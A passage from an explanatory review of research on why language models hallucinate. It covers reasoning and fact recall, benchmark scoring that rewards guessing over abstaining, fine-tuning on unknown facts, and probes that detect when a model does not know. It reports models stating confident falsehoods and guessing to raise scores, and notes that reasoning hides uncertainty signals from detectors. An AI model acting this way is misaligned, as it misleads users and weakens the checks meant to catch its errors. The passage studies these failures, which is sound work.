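The lists may still have contained hints. The filter removed statements that linked the answer to the question, but kept other mentions of the answer. When Gekhman and colleagues removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the gain shrank but stayed well above the gain from filler. Even then, the list could include related facts that the model recalled only after finding the answer while thinking. The question about the tenth king also tests more than one-step recall, because counting through a list is a natural way to answer it.

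Models do not necessarily think in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction improved their answers on two sets of trivia questions, though they did not need it for mathematics or coding. Reinforcement learning on trivia questions also improved recall.

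### False facts in the thinking

A model that generates related facts while reasoning may get some of them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini with web search to check the facts in 100 reasoning samples per question. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of samples whose facts were all correct and in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

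Difficult questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared samples for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its success rate without them. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, below the slope of 1 expected if false facts made no difference. This evidence is weaker than it appears because some rates came from as few as ten samples, and random variation in the rates without false facts would by itself pull the slope below 1. The researchers also told the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so some obscure but true facts may have counted as false.

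Even a real difference within questions would not show that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since both could result from an earlier mistake. Inserting a false fact into otherwise identical thinking would be a better test.

False facts in the reasoning are still a warning sign that the answer may be wrong. Keeping only samples whose facts were all correct would have raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But checking the facts requires web search, and a system with web search could look up the answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding correct intermediate facts during training, so that the model doesn't need this check when people use it.

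### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card, a report on safety tests, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
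| SimpleQA, accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave more right answers than o1 but also twice as many false ones. OpenAI's explanation is that o3 "tends to make more claims overall". The figures fit this if the rates of right and false answers are both shares of all questions. They seem to be, since they add up to about 100% for o3 and o4-mini on SimpleQA. On that reading, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of the PersonQA questions, and o3 to only 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 therefore answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones.

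All three models think before answering, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results to its smaller size, which leaves it with less world knowledge, and said more research was needed to explain the rest. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that PersonQA is an internal OpenAI benchmark with few published details, and doubted that the result deserved so many headlines.

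### Which kinds of reasoning training hurt

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares three of the ways developers teach models to think. Some models learn first from worked examples of long reasoning (supervised fine-tuning) and then from rewards for correct solutions, mostly in mathematics and coding (reinforcement learning). Others go through only the first stage or only the second. For each group, the table shows the model whose average accuracy changed most compared with a version of it or a related model that does not think.

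| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models with both stages improved on both benchmarks. Average accuracy fell for all eight models with only one stage, though for Qwen3-14B the drop was just 0.4 points.

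Yao and colleagues found two faults that were more common in some of the one-stage models. A model may repeat the same faulty idea until it runs out of space, or give a final answer that contradicts its thinking. One model concluded that Freddie Keppard founded the Red Hot Peppers, then answered "Fred Hager". The paper marks Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's. In one model trained only by reinforcement learning, repetition appeared in about 18% of the wrong SimpleQA answers and contradictions in about 5%, so together they explain less than a quarter of its errors.

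These results are weaker evidence about false answers than the title suggests, because Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, which falls equally whether a model answers falsely, abstains or never finishes. They also compared finished models from different developers instead of training their own, so the groups differed in more than their training recipes.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares several pairs of models, including DeepSeek-R1 and its predecessor DeepSeek-V3, on three other benchmarks and finds many more hallucinations after reasoning training. The different benchmarks and measures may each explain part of the conflict with the more favourable findings. The choice of measure matters because a model that abstains less can give both more right answers and more false ones, as o3 did. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026)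 describes the effect of the full two-stage training as still under debate.

### Training that discourages "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, give more direct evidence because they trained the models themselves. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, and measured how often each declined to answer unanswerable questions before and after. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other models also declined less often after training.

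In one example from Shi and colleagues, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. The researchers then removed the condition that the numbers start with 1, which leaves more than one possible answer. A model with the standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and calculated that the erased one was 37. That answer works if the numbers run from 27 to 44, but 7 still works if they run from 1 to 69. The model's arithmetic was right, but it wrongly made the question answerable by assuming how many numbers there were.

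The standard training rewarded correct answers and gave nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. With this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after standard training, and 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as "Where are all aliens located?", compared with 9%. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model still declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems.

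The 99% figure does not show that the model had learned to tell what it knows from what it doesn't, because a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. Shi and colleagues checked for lost accuracy only on mathematics, so they could not tell whether the model had also stopped answering factual questions it used to get right.

### When thinking helps and when it produces guesses

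How much thinking helps depends on whether the model has stored the fact and whether it still declines to answer when it can't recall it. Suppose a model would decline 100 questions without thinking, has stored the answers to 50 of them, and can recall half of those by thinking. If it then answers all 100, it gives 25 more right answers and, apart from lucky guesses, 75 more wrong ones. If it answers only when recall succeeds, it gives the 25 right answers without adding any wrong ones. If the questions were so obscure that it had stored only 10 of the answers, answering all 100 would add about 5 right answers and 95 wrong ones.

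Longer answers are also more likely to contain a mistake. If each claim is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, an answer with five claims has no errors 77% of the time, and one with 15 claims only 46% of the time. So if a model's answers get longer, more of them can contain a mistake even when its individual claims become more accurate.

Later models show both effects. Thinking greatly improved recall in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on WikiProfile. On HalluHard, it lowered GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate by five percentage points when the model had no web search. But on AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 at its high thinking setting seldom abstained when it lacked the right answer. The AA-Omniscience scores don't isolate the effect of thinking. Still, hallucination rates differ so widely among the leading models of late 2026 that high rates don't seem to be inevitable as models become more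 capable.

### Errors that are harder to detect

Many tools for detecting hallucinations look for signs of uncertainty, such as a low probability for the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning before answering can hide these signs. In one example, a model wrongly answers that the Earth is closest to the Sun "during the summer". A detector gives this answer a high hallucination score when the model answers directly, but only an average one when the same answer follows several steps of explanation.

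On a set of multiple-choice science questions, thinking first raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 67.4% to 87.9%. It also made the model far more confident, including in its wrong answers. The probability of an answer became a worse guide to whether it was right, as measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. With thinking, AUROC fell from 78.2% to 70.2%.

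Part of this fall may occur because thinking changes which errors remain. If thinking corrects the answers the model was least sure of, the remaining errors are ones that were always harder to detect. Comparing only the questions the model got wrong both with and without thinking would help separate this effect from a real loss of warning signs.

The model still gave far fewer wrong answers with thinking (12.1%) than without it (32.6%). A detector would have to catch about 63% of the errors made without thinking to leave as few undetected. Thinking is therefore probably worthwhile on questions like these even with a weaker detector, although users who see a false answer will find it more convincing.

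Cheng and colleagues also tested detectors on open questions and summaries. Performance declined more for methods that rely on a model's internal vectors, or on asking it how certain it is, than for those that sample several answers and compare them. A model may argue confidently for a different wrong answer each time. Comparing the answers would reveal this, but would miss an error that the model repeats every time.

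## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

A model that lacks a fact, or fails to recall it, can avoid a false answer by saying "I don't know", but it often guesses instead. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

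The example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which gives a separate explanation for each stage of training. Pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable. Later stages could remove them, but developers choose and tune models using tests that reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

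### From writing a text to judging it

False statements in the training text are one obvious source of false answers, so Kalai and colleagues assume that there are none. They then compare two tasks: writing a valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. A language model can do both, because it gives every text a probability, and we can treat the more probable texts as the ones it judges valid. They prove that a calibrated model that judges badly must also write badly. The argument has four steps:

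1. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into the valid texts, V, and the errors, E. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
2. The training texts come from a probability distribution *p* that never produces an error. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂. Its error rate, err = p̂(E), is the total probability it gives to errors.
3. Make a test in which half the items are valid texts drawn from *p* and half are errors picked at random.
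4. Use the model as a judge that accepts a text *x* if p̂(x) > 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The share of test items it misjudges is errᵢᵢᵥ, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid".

Theorem 1 then states that

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term is δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts the judge accepts. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives those texts and their total probability in the training distribution. A small δ is a weak form of calibration.

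The factor of two arises in each of the two ways the judge can misjudge a text. An error that the judge accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The judge may also reject valid texts. Suppose these have a total probability *r* in the training distribution, so they make up *r*/2 of the test. The total probability the model gives to all rejected texts, including errors, must then be within δ of *r*. The model gives each rejected text a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, and the rest must go to errors.

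An invented example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the distribution consists of true statements of 100 people's birthdays, all equally likely, but the training sample happened to omit these people. The model has no information about their birthdays, so it gives the same probability to every date for every person. There are 36,500 possible statements, of which 100 are true and 36,400 are false. Each has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the cutoff of 1/36,400, so the judge rejects them all. It misclassifies every true statement and no false ones, which makes errᵢᵢᵥ = 1/2. Since it accepts nothing, δ = 0. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 100/36,400, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

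A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, and the theorem allows for this through δ. Such a model puts all its probability on a response that is rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound drops to about zero. Pretraining works against this outcome. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted texts by a common factor, then rescaling so that the total is still 1. They show that δ is the rate at which this change would raise or lower the quantity that pretraining minimises. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment of this kind would improve the model's predictions, so a well-trained model should have a δ near zero.

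### Facts that appear exactly once

The theorem doesn't indicate which facts a model will get wrong, but Theorem 3 estimates the error rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a pattern. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list, and that "I don't know" also counts as valid. A singleton is a question whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. A calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should give a false birthday at least about 20% of the time.

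The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where K is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. Suppose the training data contain 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then sr is 0.20, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015. With δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is 18%. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guarantee falls to about 8%. The round figure of 20% is thus a good approximation only for very large collections.

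The theorem concerns facts that the training data omit, not the singletons themselves. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method that memorises every fact it has seen, including those seen once, and in the example with 100 million statements it would still be wrong up to 20.1% of the time. The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the training data missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Real models should do worse than a method that memorises everything it has seen, because they often fail to store facts that appear only a few times.

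The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contains the proof. Since the model has never seen the answer to an omitted question, we can imagine drawing that answer at random after training. Nothing in the model can depend on it, so on average the judge is right about these questions only half the time. Applying Theorem 1 then doubles that failure rate.

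Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated model answers "I don't know" to a question about as often as that answer appears in the training text, and people write it when they lack a fact themselves. An obituary gives the date of birth because its writer knew it. A model that imitates obituaries learns to give a date, whether or not it has stored the right one.

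### What the theorems leave out

Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk on the 2025 version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The *Nature* article cites later experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. But real facts are rarely as arbitrary as the theorem assumes, because a model can sometimes guess them from clues such as a person's name.

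Singletons also don't explain some common errors. Invented references were long among the best-known hallucinations, even though most books and papers appear many times in the training text, on their authors' web pages and in other people's references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They give letter counting as another example of a task that models are poorly suited to. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, probably because models process tokens rather than letters.

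A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from only the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences. If the two sentences are equally common and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has learned from.

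Failure to recall stored facts is a larger gap. In WikiProfile, the facts that GPT-5 had stored but couldn't recall far outnumbered those it had not stored. Theorem 1 covers these failures because it applies to errors of every kind, but it only links them to misjudgements of validity and doesn't predict how common they are.

Both theorems are informative only when δ, the measure of miscalibration, is small, as Kalai and colleagues expect it to be in models that have only been pretrained. A good assistant should have a large δ, because it should abstain where the training text would have given an answer. Something else must therefore explain why finished assistants still guess.

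### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability *c* of being right, guessing earns *c* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever *c* is above zero. Students face the same choice in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

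Two OpenAI models show how this affects a ranking. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many false answers. The last row suggests that GPT-5-mini was right to abstain so often. When prompted to guess, it abstained on about 62 fewer questions per hundred but got only about six more right. It also overtook o4-mini, which scored 20.2% with the same instruction.

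The usual remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. The expected score for answering is

c − L(1 − c)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when c > L/(1 + L), so a model should answer only above that threshold. The table gives the threshold for four penalties and the expected score of a model that answers when it is 60% likely to be right.

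| Penalty L | Answer only if *c* is above | Expected score at *c* = 0.6 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

A penalty of 1 gives the net score that AA-Omniscience uses. The right penalty depends on the purpose, because a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for a lift's load limit could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that the question itself include the scoring rule, which they call an open rubric. Instead of a penalty of L = 3, the prompt could state that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. Either rule makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. With the rule stated in the question, the same model could guess in a quiz and abstain on a safety question.

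### The experiment with stated and unstated rules

Kalai and colleagues added a simple check to four leading models to see how the scoring rule affects the case for a safer system. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it gave "I don't know". They ran the questions first with no scoring rule in the prompt, and then with stated rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

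The table shows average scores per 100 questions, without the check and then with it. A penalty of 0 gives plain accuracy.

| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
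| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When no rule was stated, the check lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell by seven points, even though its share of wrong answers also fell, from about 44% to 14%. A developer comparing versions by accuracy would have rejected the one with the check, although it was safer. When rules were stated, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties.

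However, the gain in accuracy under a stated penalty of 0 came from a different procedure. The prompt told the model never to abstain, so the system picked the better of two conflicting answers instead of withholding them. That procedure might have raised accuracy even without a stated rule. It is fairer to compare a system that adapts to a stated rule with one that always withholds doubtful answers. The first can do well on both accuracy and penalised scores, while the second loses on accuracy.

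Stating the rule helped even without the check. With a penalty of L = 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Kalai and colleagues report in their extended data that, in all but one case, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Even so, without the check, all four models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. A score below zero at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models evidently overestimated how likely they were to be right, or failed to act on the rule.

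### What popular benchmarks reward

These incentives matter because many benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests from four leaderboards, most of them as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two multiple-choice exams without such an option, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, an unhelpful reply earns 3 or 4, while a fair one with factual errors can earn 5 or 6.

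Some of the nine tests do little to encourage guessing about facts. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions, such as writing a summary without commas, and SWE-bench runs the code that a model writes to fix a bug. Abstaining is of little use in either test. The finding matters most for tests of knowledge, where a false answer looks just like a true one.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a measure of hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly but stated 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

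The survey shows what the tests reward, but not that the rewards caused the guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and finished models by their scores. This is plausible, but they did not train models under different scoring rules. The mathematics experiments by Shi and colleagues are better evidence that rewards can lead models to guess, because training without credit for "I don't know" made models decline to answer less often. The influence of public leaderboards is harder to isolate.

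Open rubrics also differ from everyday use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely include a penalty for errors in their questions. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty and still guess in ordinary conversation. Tests with a hidden but sensible penalty are closer to everyday use, but someone has to decide how bad each error is.

### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

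Guessing might also begin in supervised fine-tuning, before any rewards. The people who write the example answers know facts that the model does not, so when the model learns to reproduce those answers, it may also learn to state facts it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of examples that contain such facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

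They first sorted questions by what Google's PaLM 2-S already knew. They put each question in ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was right in all ten prompts, "maybe known" if it was right in only some, and "weakly known" if only the random samples were ever right. If no answer was right, the fact was "unknown", as it was for 36% of the questions. The model might still have given the right answer to some of these questions if they had been worded differently.

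Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Where training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. As it learned more, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula described the pattern well:

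Accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × k − 8.3 × u

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is known and half unknown, a model should score about 41% after learning only the known half and about 36% after learning both. The damage was greatest in a model trained for 50 passes on only unknown facts. It answered 56% of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 98% for a model trained equally long on highly known facts.

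This confirms that new facts can do harm, but it doesn't show that they teach a model to guess. The test counted wrong answers to questions the model could often answer before, so it may have lost access to those facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue for this explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known well. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed stable.

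To find the cause, they taught the model up to a million invented places and the country each was in. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". At a million facts, the model's score on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names, but by at most 4 with the identifiers. Both sets contained the same number of new facts, so a shortage of storage space cannot explain the difference. Both also trained the model to give answers it did not know, so a general habit of answering without knowledge cannot explain it either.

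Kaplan and colleagues explain the result by interference. If the model represents two places by similar vectors, an update that links the first to a country also affects the second. In simplified form,

change in the score of an answer for the old place = η × A × ρ

where η is the size of the training step, A depends on how strongly the update favours that answer, and ρ is the overlap between the vectors of the two names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece. In a version with 10,000 facts, the researchers made four sets of names that resembled real places to different degrees. Accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, in the same order as the overlap.

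These results are strong evidence for interference, but they don't rule out that fine-tuning also teaches guessing. A habit of guessing might carry over only to questions that resemble the training examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites related earlier work, which found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers they learned for unfamiliar training examples. Kaplan and colleagues also define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model used to get right, which excludes guesses on questions it could never answer. A direct test of guessing would use those questions and count how often the model abstained before and after fine-tuning.

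The effect is probably smaller in ordinary post-training. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points below where it started. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) also reproduces the 2024 result and cites studies that found more hallucinations in long answers and in models trained on instruction data.

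### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can avoid hallucinating. They treat the truth as a function that assigns the correct output to every possible input, and count any mismatch as a hallucination. Results from learning theory imply that every computable model fails to match some such function. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala made the simpler point that a model that gives every text some probability will occasionally write a false one. They considered this too weak to be useful, since the chance might be tiny, so they set out to estimate the rate.

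OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025 version of the work, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Xu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they count any failure to give the correct output as a hallucination. By that definition they are right that no model can avoid them all, since "I don't know" counts as one whenever an answer exists. The post's definition, a confident falsehood, is closer to what worries users. A model will always have gaps in its knowledge, but it can avoid stating confident falsehoods, for example by declining every question.

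Other impossibility results depend on what the model must produce. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections of formal languages, an opponent who chooses the examples can keep any algorithm from ever generating a correct string. This result assumes a hostile opponent and a task of generating strings rather than deciding when to stop. According to Kalai and colleagues, earlier theorems show that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid texts or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. A cautious assistant accepts a narrower range to avoid producing invalid texts.

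How many right answers a model loses by abstaining depends on how well its abstentions pick out the answers that would have been wrong. In the SimpleQA experiment without a stated rule, the consistency check removed about one right answer for every four wrong ones with GPT-5, and about one right answer for every two wrong ones with Gemini 3 Pro.

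## Do models register internally that they do not know?

To abstain on the right questions, a model or its operator has to identify likely errors before a user sees them. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) lists ways to do this using the probabilities of the answer, the agreement among repeated answers, and the vectors inside the model. A developer can also ask the model whether its answer is right.

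### Probabilities, repeated answers and probes

The probability of an answer is the easiest sign of uncertainty to obtain, because the model computes it anyway. A developer can set a threshold and withhold any answer whose probability falls below it. However, a right answer can fall below the threshold when its probability is split among several wordings.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, avoids this by comparing meanings. The tester asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, then

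semantic entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is zero when all the answers fall in one group, and rises as they spread over more groups. The table applies the formula to three questions with ten invented answers each, first treating each different wording as a separate group and then grouping the answers by meaning.

| Question | Ten answers | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who invented the telephone? | Alexander Graham Bell (5), Bell (4), A. G. Bell (1) | 1.36 | 0 |
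| When did the provincial museum open? | 1921 (4), 1934 (3), 1908 (2), 1950 (1) | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney (10) | 0 | 0 |

Measured by wording alone, the model's uncertainty appears almost as high for the telephone question as for the museum question. Grouping the answers by meaning corrects this, but it doesn't help with the last question, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time and its uncertainty appears as low as if the answer were right.

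A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. They run the model on a few thousand questions, record the vector *h* at a chosen layer and token, and label each answer right or wrong. They then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

comes out high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The language model itself does not change. If the probe also works on new questions, the vectors contain something that goes together with being right, but the probe does not reveal what. It could be the fame of the subject, since models are right more often about famous subjects. Nor does a successful probe show that the model uses the same information when it writes its answer.

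### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Early results were encouraging. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) cites work from 2022, the year Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, as showing that models broadly represent their uncertainty about what they know. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues reported that a model may encode the right answer internally and still consistently give a wrong one. The Inside-Out experiments later found the same in some cases.

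Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a more specific signal of whether a model recognises a name. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

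They then examined the models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each internal vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

For any input, most of the amounts *a* are zero. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature, and a feature is active when its amount is above zero. Ferrando and colleagues measured how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names. Some features were active almost only on one group, and the best of these, in the middle layers, separated known from unknown names for all four types of entity. The leading "unknown" feature was active on Wilson Brown, an invented player, and on slightly misstated names of famous people and films, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". "Unknown" features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs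 released after the models' training data ended.

These features affect whether the model declines to answer. In the smaller chat model, adding the "unknown" direction to the internal vectors produced refusals on almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, although it lowered refusals only slightly overall. The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own, so these tests show the effect of a very large change. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's parameters sharply reduced refusals, which is better evidence of what the feature does in normal use. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

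Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the pretrained model, before anyone had trained it to decline questions. Post-training seems to have connected refusal to an existing recognition signal. The "unknown" direction also weakened the attention that normally carries a subject's attributes to the end of the prompt, which is the last step in Geva and colleagues' account of recall.

Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude. The model declines to answer by default because a circuit that leads to "I don't know" is active unless a "known entity" feature suppresses it. Anthropic's researchers suspect that many hallucinations occur when this feature wrongly suppresses the circuit.

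We would expect this mistake when a name is only half familiar. The name of a little-known painter may be familiar enough to suppress the model's default refusal even though the model has stored no details about the painter, whereas an invented name would leave the refusal in place. This would explain why models in HalluHard abstained more often on invented subjects than on obscure real ones.

Ferrando and colleagues' experiments don't test this explanation well, because they discarded entities with exactly one correct attribute, which probably include many half-familiar names. The high scores in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* don't test it either, because they come from separating invented names from real ones. A probe did this perfectly from the fifth layer onward, and a measure that needed no training scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. Real names that the model barely knows are harder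 to classify, and users are more likely to ask about them than about invented ones.

### False answers that look like recall

A model can also be wrong about a name it knows well. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it may answer "Chicago", because text about Obama often mentions Chicago. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an associated hallucination. In an unassociated hallucination, the model makes little use of the subject. For example, a model that has stored nothing about a person named Brenda Johnston may still answer that she was born in Portland.

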